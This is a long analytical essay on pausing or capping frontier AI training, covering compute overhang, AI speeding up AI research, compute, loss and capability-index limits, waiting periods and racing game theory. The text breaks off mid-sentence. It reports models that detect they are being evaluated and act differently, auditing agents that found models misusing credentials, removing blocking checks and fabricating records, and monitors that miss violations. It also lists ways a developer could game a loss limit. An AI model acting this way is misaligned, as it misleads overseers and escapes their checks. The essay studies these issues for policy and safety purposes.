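In 2023 Christiano thought developers were neglecting agents in favour of larger models, and that working on agents sooner would leave fewer easy improvements to be made in a hurry later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, because researchers could then study failures in systems much like the ones they feared.

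If *g* is the number of days given back and *v* is the value of a later day, measured in present days, then

net gain from speeding up by one day = g × v − 1

With his numbers, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the trade breaks even. Changing either number gives quite different answers.

| Days given back | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
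| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano was sympathetic to any value from 0 to 0.9 for the days given back. He expected the value of time for policy work to double several more times, which would make the right-hand column plausible. These ranges are too wide to show whether speeding up agents is good or bad, but the estimate identifies the two quantities to argue about.

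The amount given back is probably smaller now, because agents and reinforcement learning are no longer neglected as they were in 2023. Christiano reasoned that neglected areas give back the most, since they have the most room to grow when money arrives, and that heavily funded areas may give back nothing, or even a negative amount.

For a delay, the signs are reversed. Developers gain a day now and lose *g* days to catching up afterwards, so the net gain is 1 − *g* × *v*. If they catch up completely and a later day is worth two days now, each day of delay is a net loss of one day. This is a serious objection to pausing too early. It is weaker in 2026 than in 2023 because models are now powerful enough for researchers to study real failures in them, so the present may already be the valuable period Christiano had in mind.

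### A one-year halt

How completely developers would catch up depends mainly on chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

Suppose a developer's largest run uses 100 units of computation, its runs grow in line with chip sales, and it trains a new model every six months. A halt begins just after the 100-unit run and lasts a year.

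| Month | Size of run without a halt | Size of run with a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 158 | none |
| 12 | 250 | 250 |
| 18 | 395 | 395 |

The developer goes from 100 units to 250 in one step instead of two, and from then on its runs are as large as if the halt had never happened. The world has gone six months without the 158-unit model. Evaluators have also lost the chance to study that model before the 250-unit one, and they learn what to look for in a new model partly from the one before it.

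Faster growth would make the step larger. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3 times a year, and computation for training frontier language models has grown roughly 5 times a year since 2020. On those trends, the first run after the halt would use 330 or 500 units. A longer halt would make a much bigger difference. At 2.5 times a year, a two-year halt would produce a step of 6.25 times, and the five-year ban in AI Impacts' illustration would produce one of about 98 times.

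More efficient methods multiply the effect. If researchers running small experiments during the year found ways to halve the computation needed for a given result, a 250-unit run would achieve what previously took 500 units.

### What would soften the jump

A halt might also slow the growth of chips. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would reduce investment in chip design, chip production and research, and that fewer people would enter the field. A developer short of these could not catch up immediately when the halt ended. If growth during a year-long halt fell from 2.5 times to 1.6 times, the first run afterwards would use 160 units instead of 250. Once normal growth resumed, the developer would stay about six months behind its old path, so about half of the year's delay would last.

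That argument works best for a pause that cuts the whole industry's income. The proposal here keeps existing models in use, and demand for them already exceeds what the available chips can serve, so chip makers would have little reason to cut production. The shortage does, however, discourage large training runs, because every chip moved to one would mean lost sales.

Money is also a restraint. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre cost nearly $10 billion, and Epoch AI argues that uncertain returns make a sudden, enormous increase in spending unlikely. A company that had trained nothing large for a year would probably be even less sure of its returns. This is a good reason to doubt a hundredfold jump, but only a weak reason to doubt a 2.5-fold one, since the chips would already be in place.

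AI Impacts looked for a clear example of overhang in other technologies and found none. Second Thoughts, however, describes the AI boom itself as the release of an overhang. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, huge amounts of text were digital, and most office work had moved to computers. This case shows that an overhang can produce very rapid growth, but since no ban preceded it, it doesn't show that a halt would create a large overhang.

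The way the limit ends may matter most, because governments and developers can choose it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists several ways the limit could end suddenly, including an expiry date, a court ruling and a change of mind after a rival's breakthrough. Developers could instead scale up in stages. In the example above, they might train a 158-unit model in month 12, a 250-unit model in month 15 and a 395-unit model in month 18. Each step would be the usual size, but evaluators would have three months with each model instead of six.

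### Existing models now speed up research

All these examples are based on research continuing at its old pace during a halt, which is no longer a safe assumption. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to internal data on training, computation and unreleased models. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

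METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz quotes a narrower estimate, based only on Anthropic's version of the capability index, that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

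METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the speed of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

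The evidence from staff is harder to interpret. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, they would not mean that progress was 12 times as fast. If half the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments to finish, doing everything else 12 times as fast would make the whole project only 1.85 times as fast.

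Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is somewhat more generous, and guesses that overall progress would double if research labour worked about five times as fast. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, inferred from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. That inference depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

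METR also gave reasons its figure could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Further automation of research could instead make the figure too low.

Readers can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement. A doubling is still the best outside estimate available, but it covers only one company.

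### Whether a limit on large runs still slows progress

If Anthropic's rate of progress doubled without faster growth in training computation, a cap on computation would not affect the main cause of the doubling, and existing models could keep helping researchers find better methods. Suppose that, at the old pace, new methods halved the computation needed each year. At twice the pace, they would cut it to a quarter each year, and the 250-unit run after a one-year halt would do the work of 1,000 old units instead of 500.

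More chips would also provide more AI help with AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. A developer with a constant share of that capacity could have run 4.6 times as many copies of the same model, and many of them could have worked on AI research.

A limit would still slow some progress. Anthropic's staff reported larger gains as their models improved, so delaying the next base model should delay some of the next speed-up. Pachocki says meaningful progress in methods tends to go with access to computation, and that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI. Without large runs, researchers could not be sure which of their small-scale discoveries worked on large models. When they tried them after the limit ended, some would fail and others might work better than expected.

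People are still doing the most important parts of the research. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the core of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that already run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and possible future agents that build and train their successors. The closer developers come to having such future agents, the less a limit on large runs would achieve on its own. For now, a one-year halt would probably delay stronger models by some months, but less than a year. Restricting the research itself could lengthen the delay, but compliance would be much harder to check than with a limit on large runs.

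### What people would give up

Pachocki hopes that future aligned AI will advance science, develop new therapies and make material goods abundant. A delay postpones these benefits, and a treatment that arrives a year late may be no use to someone with a fatal illness. Waiting could also have held back recent work in mathematics, since OpenAI might have had few of its 2026 results if it had stopped before its base model reached a loss of about 0.76.

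How much is lost depends on how much of the delay lasts. If developers catch up within months, most of the benefits arrive only months late, but most of the extra time for safety work disappears. Many benefits also depend on things other than the newest model, such as clinical trials. And people are far from making full use of existing models. The share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, according to Epoch AI, which suggests that many researchers had only just begun using it.

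As a rough comparison, suppose a year's delay caused a million deaths by postponing treatments, and the worst outcome of unsafe AI would be the death of all 8 billion people. The delay would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of that outcome by more than one in 8,000. Critics can object that almost any delay passes this test if the feared disaster is large enough. A stronger objection is that a delay could also increase the risk, in which case the million deaths would be an additional loss.

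### The defence argument

A delay could increase risk by leaving defenders too weak. Pachocki calls the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He thinks agents will soon be able to break into all but the most secure infrastructure, and that some will pursue their own goals or go further than the people who instructed them intended. He also expects AI to enable new dangers such as engineered pathogens. People will need powerful, aligned AI to secure systems, stop rogue agents in real time and invent protections that don't exist yet.

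The strongest form of the argument is that attackers may not obey the limit. Suppose a stronger model could find 100 serious flaws in a power company's software and the best permitted model could find 70 of them. The company could fix those 70 and still be open to attack by anyone who had secretly trained or stolen the stronger model. Running the permitted model more times might find some of the remaining 30, but the company wouldn't know how many it had missed.

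Pachocki makes the related point that concrete advances in safety research have often come from general progress in AI. Reasoning models, for instance, made it possible to monitor a chain of thought. He also doubts that researchers can soon develop a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations without help from more powerful AI. He says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which supports his case. But GPT-6 Astra can also reshape its written reasoning much more easily, which can make it harder to check.

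The defence argument is weaker if the limit also binds the likely attackers, since their models would then be no more capable than the defenders'. It is stronger if some developers stay outside the limit, because open models are already close enough to closed ones in cybersecurity that these developers could catch up well within a one-year halt. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had suffered a cyber incident, which is some evidence that the danger has not yet reached ordinary people. But such polls would probably miss a quiet intrusion into a power network.

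Developers can also do much of the defensive work with existing models. Pachocki says there is a narrow window to use the best available models to make critical systems more secure. Developers can do that during a halt, which may free up staff and chips for it. Pachocki also warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness, and he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

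### What the time could buy

Existing models could also do much of the safety research. In one Anthropic project, agents using Claude closed 97 percent of a measured performance gap, using 800 hours of computation at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent in a week. Problems with a clear score, like this one, are the most promising to hand over to models. Anthropic has also compared the next steps that models and human researchers chose in research sessions. The best model's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, so models may increasingly help to choose problems as well. However, holding back their successors could also hold back this help.

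Developers could use the time to improve their monitors, repair training tasks that reward cheating, and run the missing comparison between a heavily trained smaller model and a lightly trained larger one at equal performance. Governments would need time to set up oversight. Pachocki wants safety standards that all developers must meet before they continue, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. These enforcers would need trained staff and access to the models before they could start work.

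Developers could easily spend a year on such work and achieve little, so they should set targets before the delay begins. A monitor might have to catch 95 percent of planted violations in cases its designers have never seen. Software companies might have to repair a stated share of the serious flaws that AI finds, since a list of unrepaired flaws mostly helps attackers. Developers could also publish what share of their computation went to safety research before and during the delay. If that share hardly changed, the year would mainly have added to the overhang.

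The hardest thing to show is that a safety method will work on a model nobody has trained yet. To get some idea using existing models, developers could have one team develop a method using only GPT-5.6 Sol or weaker models, and another team test it, without adjustments, on GPT-6 Astra. If the method fails there, it probably isn't ready for models trained after the halt.

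## What an agreement would measure and limit

Developers who agree to hold back their next large training runs must first define which runs the agreement covers. They could set the limit by how much computation a model takes to train, how well it predicts text, what it can do, or how long they must wait before using it. A poor choice could stop a fairly harmless model and allow a more dangerous one. It could also treat a readable scaffold around an old model as a new model, which would defeat the proposal's purpose.

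### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to measure training compute. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶, according to 机器之心.

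These laws impose duties on developers above the threshold but don't forbid them to exceed it. An agreement could make the same threshold a limit. Developers can estimate the computation before a training run begins, so they could tell beforehand whether it would break the rule.

The amount of computation used to train a model is an increasingly poor guide to what it can do. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assume that AI advances through more pretraining, but companies were turning to longer reasoning instead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue OpenAI's earlier trend. Epoch AI estimates that it took less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A limit set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, which is more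 capable.

Better methods also let developers achieve more under the same ceiling, which is how most of the Claude models of 2026 could stay below 10²⁶ FLOP. 机器之心 reports that many used far less. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run, even if nothing limited the speed of its research. He still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource in AI research overall.

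Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by two thirds each year. After three years, a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow a model that had once required 2.7 × 10²⁷. To keep the ceiling equally strict, regulators would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10²⁴. The lower ceiling would also stop less efficient developers from training much weaker models. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. About two years of progress at this rate would cancel out that reduction.

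Developers could also exploit how the rule counts computation. A company might train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, keep it in-house, and use it to write training data for a second model trained with only 5 × 10²⁵. If the rule covers only released models, the company has complied. The introductory text of the EU law closes part of this gap by counting pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning together. But someone must then decide how much of the first model's computation counts toward the second, and how to divide it if the first model helped to make ten others.

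### A limit on pretraining loss

A limit on loss still works when training methods improve, because a method that improves prediction lowers the loss however little computation it uses. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Under his proposal, developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

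Pachocki is most concerned about pretraining research, where he thinks AI could bring a rush of fundamental advances as early as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. He doubts that alignment and monitoring would improve fast enough to keep up. Such advances would show up in a model's loss whether people or AI systems made them.

The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is the obvious place for a first limit, though Pachocki doesn't say that the limit should be there. He expects models in that window to have new abilities, be harder to audit, and be more aware of being tested. OpenAI's November model was at 0.732. At the 2026 rate that Cotra and Denain found, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model and 0.68 after about four. If the trend continues, developers would have to agree on a limit very early in 2027 for it to apply before models reach the window.

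The milestone may be the harder part to agree on. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors," for example, could mean a tool that works on one company's models in the lab, or one that outside testers have failed to defeat on several companies' models.

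Some experimental evidence supports limits on loss. Du et al. (2024) compared models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, and found that those with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold. But the equal performance held only for models with the same body of training text, the same way of splitting text into tokens and the same network design, all of which differ between competing companies.

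Pachocki expects small drops in loss to matter more near the floor. Nobody knows where the floor is, so later limits are hard to space. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 percent of the avoidable error. If it is 0.40, the same step removes 17 percent. Limits spaced 0.02 apart would therefore allow unequal steps in capability, and developers couldn't tell in advance which steps would be large.

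### Comparing losses between companies

Microsoft's loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base can be compared directly with OpenAI's figures because Microsoft used the same test set and the same tokens. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this a special case. He said other companies might have to report bits per byte and would need different test sets.

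A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an ordinary English letter takes one. Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are, since there is more to predict in a long token than in a short one. Dividing by the number of bytes removes this effect:

bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

The factor ln 2, about 0.693, converts natural logarithms to bits. The table below assumes that OpenAI's losses use natural logarithms and that its tokens average 4 bytes on this test set. OpenAI has not published either detail. The last column gives the loss that an equally good model would have if its tokens averaged 3 bytes.

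| | Loss with 4-byte tokens | Bits per byte | Loss with 3-byte tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 0.295 | 0.614 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 0.274 | 0.571 |
| Top of Pachocki's window | 0.70 | 0.252 | 0.525 |
| Bottom of the window | 0.68 | 0.245 | 0.510 |

A company could train a model with 3-byte tokens that matches MAI-2 Base but has a reported loss of 0.614, which would seem well past the window. A limit in bits per byte would treat the two models equally.

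This conversion doesn't help when the test texts differ. Computer code is usually easier to predict than prose, and a company's models may be especially good at predicting code in the company's own style. Faisal reports that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, so Anthropic's figure of 0.225 for its November model can't be compared with the figures in the middle column, though it looks as if it would fit there.

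*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) suggests a way to convert between them. It found that the losses of models trained on different data are related by shifted power laws, roughly of the form

L₂ − E₂ = K × (L₁ − E₁)ᵏ

Here L₁ and L₂ are the two losses, E₁ and E₂ are the levels they can't fall below, and K and k are numbers estimated from pairs of models. The relation held even when one set of training data was entirely code and another had none. Two companies could each train a few small models, measure them on both test sets, and use the fitted curve to translate a limit. But the curve would have to be extrapolated far beyond the small models, and a company could choose which small models to submit in order to get a generous translation. It would be simpler to use a test set that an outside body writes and keeps secret.

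### Kaplan's objections

In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to using it for a limit. The most obvious is that it would miss gains from reinforcement learning. In his example, a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876, but allowed o3, with a loss of 0.902, although o3 scored higher on the capability index (149 to 137). Faisal quotes Kaplan's general conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

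The example is correct but somewhat unfair to Pachocki. OpenAI had used much more reinforcement learning on o3 than on GPT-4.5, and a limit on base models is meant to prevent what developers could later build from them. If the work that added 22 points to GPT-4o had added as much to GPT-4.5, the resulting model would have scored 159, 10 points more than o3. Pachocki also lists advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure, and he asks for other measurements alongside it.

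Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note of 5 December in which METR staff suggest that loss and the index can diverge because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. An extra 10,000 tokens of reasoning may help one model a great deal and another very little, even if their base models predict text equally well. Both Epoch AI's index and METR's own let models use tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect this skill, which loss doesn't measure. METR presents this as a hypothesis. If it is right, a developer under a loss limit would benefit from improving its models' use of long written reasoning, which is what Christiano hoped for, provided that the writing stays informative.

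Kaplan's second objection is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Companies usually want a low loss, but under a limit they would want a high one. The account in 机器之心 lists several ways to get it without weakening the finished model:

- Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could skip part of this stage and make up for it later.
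- They could add a second training objective, so that the model isn't optimised only for predicting the next token.
- They could use text diffusion, as in DiffusionGemma, which has no ordinary next-token loss.
- They could leave the test text in a format that the model rarely saw in training.

None of this costs a developer much money, because customers don't pay for low loss. Lowering a capability score, by contrast, would mean selling a worse product or lying about what the product can do, and auditors have a better chance of catching that lie.

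Stricter rules for measuring the loss would make most of these tricks harder. Testers could try several formats, finish the last stage of training themselves on a copy of the model, and record the lowest loss they reach. If the agreement banned models with a loss below 0.70, a model that its developer reported at 0.71 would break the limit if testers got the copy down to 0.69. The rule would also need to cover later stages of training, since Kaplan warns that developers could slip next-token prediction into reinforcement learning. A text-diffusion model would need a different test.

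Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, and Anthropic already runs thousands of environments in which a flawed reward could do damage. He accepts that stronger base models can do more hidden reasoning, but he expects the models that monitor them to improve too. He therefore considers it riskier to limit pretraining and leave reinforcement learning unrestricted. The evidence from o3 supports his concern about reinforcement learning. His confidence in stronger monitors is less convincing, because GPT-6.2 Astra missed half of GPT-6 Astra's violations in one British simulation even when it could read the whole chain of thought.

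### Capability indexes and direct tests

Kaplan would put more weight on what finished models can do. A capability index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. In a common version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. With *a* = 0.1, a model 10 points stronger would score 73 percent. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, so researchers can add harder benchmarks as the old ones wear out.

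Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a set of exam questions published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent and GPT-4 later scored 86.4 percent. Understanding AI points out that about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93 percent is impossible without cheating. An agreement that banned models scoring over 95 percent on MMLU would therefore never have stopped any model.

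An index lasts longer than a single benchmark, but its scores are too uncertain for a sharp limit. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with a range from 159.0 to 164.9, so nobody could say with confidence whether the model had crossed a limit of 160. The best recorded score on the index had risen by 6.6 points in the four and a half months before the model came out, which makes the range about as wide as four months of progress.

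Which models a limit would ban also depends on the version of the index. According to notes on Epoch AI, Anthropic adapted Epoch's software, using about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the two datasets, so the scores are not directly comparable. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on the public index and 169.9 on Anthropic's, so a limit of 165 would allow it under the public index but ban it under Anthropic's.

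Any score also depends on how hard the testers tried to get the best performance from the model. Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public settings, so Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra may not reflect a difference in ability. Suppose the limit is 175 and a developer's new model scores 170 in a plain scaffold. Six months later, a customer builds a better scaffold and the same model reaches 178. The developer can withdraw the model if it runs only on the developer's own computers, but not if people have downloaded its parameters.

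This dependence on elicitation is a particular problem for this proposal because a limit on the index treats ten extra points from a readable scaffold the same as ten from a stronger base model. A developer that had stopped pretraining and was improving its scaffolds would still use up its allowance, so it would have no reason to prefer the safer route. A capability limit also takes effect late, because nobody can test a model until it exists. By then the developer has paid for it, may already be using it internally, and has to protect it from theft.

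Direct tests measure narrower abilities, such as getting past a monitor or helping someone make a biological weapon. Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risks, argued in 2025 that commitments to act when a model reaches a given ability rely on accurate evaluations, and that capability evaluations were not on track to fill that role. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

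A test that finds no evasions can still leave a lot of doubt. If a model evades a monitor in 1 percent of attempts, there is a 5 percent chance that 300 independent attempts will include no evasions. A company that then ran a million sessions a day with the model would have 10,000 evasions daily.

A model's guess about the purpose of a test can also determine the result. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's test of whether models respect warnings, attempts succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when the model guessed the purpose correctly and 22.8 percent when it mistook the test for one about resisting malicious instructions. Whether the model met a 50 percent pass mark would therefore have depended largely on how the testers disguised the scenario.

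OpenAI also uses auditing agents, which search for failures using a lot of computation. According to Infobae, these agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. This kind of search would suit a limit better than a fixed test would, because the developer has no known set of questions to train for. But a search that finds nothing may have been too short, so an agreement would have to specify how much effort is enough.

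### Waiting periods and limits on speed

A time limit doesn't require measuring capability. One version, which Anthropic is trying out for 14 days at a time, is a wait between finishing a new frontier model and using it to improve its successors. The concern, as *Anthropic bremst* explains, is that if each model starts work on the next one the day after its training ends, generations could follow each other faster and faster, leaving people less time to examine each.

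The effect of a wait depends on how long developers take to build a model. If no work on the successor happens during the wait,

speed with the wait ÷ speed without it = building time ÷ (building time + wait)

| Building time | Slowdown with a 14-day wait | Slowdown with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% | 33% |
| 30 days | 32% | 75% |

A fixed wait thus restrains developers more as they get faster, which is what people worried about runaway self-improvement would want. A 90-day wait would allow a company about four generations a year, however quickly it could build models, while a 14-day wait would allow 26, which is hardly a limit. These slowdowns are upper estimates, because the previous model and the human staff can keep working on the successor during the wait.

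The easiest way to evade a waiting period is to dispute when training ended. A developer could use an unfinished version while continuing to train it, or start a new waiting period only when it gives a model a new name. Exceptions create another loophole. Anthropic lets a new model do safety work as soon as the company has cleared it for internal use. This is sensible, but a better grader built for safety research can also help train a more capable model.

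Governments could also postpone the start of large runs, but smaller experiments would offset some of the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei says such experiments will make up for some, but not all, of the delay from Anthropic's own postponement.

A limit on how much AI may speed up AI research would be more direct, and Kaplan wants developers to track that speedup. But even METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic, made with weeks of inside access, was too uncertain to prove that a company was keeping to a limit of, say, twice the old pace. Boaz Barak of OpenAI thinks a cap on the rate of progress is necessary, but Mowshowitz notes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak knows of no good way to set or implement one.

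### A combination that favours elicitation

The table shows how each candidate limit applies to the main ways of making a system more capable. The compute limit is assumed to cover all stages of a model's training.

| Source of improvement | Compute limit | Loss limit | Index limit | Wait before use in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | Restricts it | Restricts it | Restricts the result | Delays its use |
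| Better pretraining methods | No effect | Restricts them | Restricts the result | Delays their use |
| Heavy reinforcement learning | Restricts only the largest runs | No effect | Restricts the result | Delays its use |
| Network designs with more unwritten reasoning | No effect | Restricts them only if they lower loss | Restricts the result | Delays their use |
| Readable scaffolds and repeated attempts | No effect | No effect | Restricts the result | No effect |

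Only the limit on loss restrains better pretraining without restricting readable scaffolds. It should probably be the central limit in an agreement meant to favour elicitation, with further rules for heavy reinforcement learning and for reasoning that models do not write out. Kaplan prefers a package that includes loss as an early warning, the index, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a waiting period. This package would give a fuller picture of what models can do, but scaffolds would lose their advantage if the index became the binding limit.

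Reinforcement learning is hard to restrict by quantity, because a limit on its computation would also restrict the training that makes models more honest, and a single faulty environment can do damage with little computation. Conditions on the results of training would work better. Outside testers could apply the method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 to versions saved during a run, and the developer would have to stop and repair the rewards if the model increasingly sided with its grader. In the test of broken promises, o3's growing gap would have exceeded even a loose threshold of 40 percentage points at some stage. The testers would have to vary the scenarios and keep them secret, or developers could train models to pass this test too.

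Developers could agree to limit unwritten reasoning by capping the length of the tasks a model may complete without a chain of thought. The cap would apply equally to a stronger base model and to a new network design, and models could still do much longer tasks by reasoning in writing. Developers might try to evade the cap by making a model appear to need written steps for tasks it could do without them, so testers would need to be able to train a copy of the model to answer directly.

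The index would still be useful for deciding when to repeat safety tests. If a model's score rose by more than 5 points after its last full review, the developer would have to repeat the tests before using the model more widely, whatever had caused the rise. A few points of uncertainty matter less when the consequence is another review rather than a ban. A waiting period could apply after every major training run, including reinforcement learning on an old base model. Amodei's proposals for legislation would similarly require a risk assessment before each new training run and before internal use.

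Under these rules and a loss limit of 0.89, OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5. It could have trained o3, but the 22-point rise from GPT-4o would have triggered several reviews, and the growing grader gap would have interrupted the reinforcement learning. As a result, o3 might have been weaker or delayed. Since most of the gains at a constant loss have come from reinforcement learning, these rules would considerably reduce what developers could get from their existing models.

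## Whether developers would agree and keep to it

A developer that accepted such rules would give up a lot, so it would want to know what its rivals would do. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a simple way to describe this problem.

### Two companies and four outcomes

Suppose two companies each decide whether to hold back their next large training run. The numbers below stand for how well each company expects to do, counting money, reputation and safety together, with Company A's result first.

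| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each company still does better by breaking it.

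Now suppose that racing alone pays 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers are content with the existing models. A company that is sure its rival will hold back now wants to hold back too, and races only if it fears that the rival will. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *q*, then

expected result of holding back = 3q

expected result of racing = 2q + 1 × (1 − q) = q + 1

Holding back is better when *q* is above 50 percent. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and a believable promise may be enough to get developers to hold back.

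Companies lose less by holding back if they can earn more from their existing models, and better elicitation can help them do that. If the extra income added more than 1 point to both results for holding back, each company would hold back whatever the other did. A legal penalty that took more than 1 point from any company that raced would have the same effect.

A company's choice also depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose it thinks that racing carries a 30 percent chance of a disaster that would wipe out its gains. Its payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.8, and its payoff when both race falls from 1 to 0.7. The game becomes a stag hunt, and the company will hold back if it is at least 78 percent sure that its rival will.

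A company with a long lead can hold back for a while and still be ahead, so its result from holding back alone is above 0. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has such a lead over the other, since their best released models are about 3 points apart on Anthropic's capability index.

Trust is harder with more rivals. If a company is 90 percent sure, independently, that each rival will hold back, it is 59 percent sure that all of them will when there are five, and 48 percent sure when there are seven. In the stag hunt above, going from five rivals to seven would be enough to make the company race.

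### More competitors and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a fuller model in which AI development teams choose how careful to be. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and µ and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

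A high µ means that skill counts for much more than cutting corners. A second number, *e*, measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1, so

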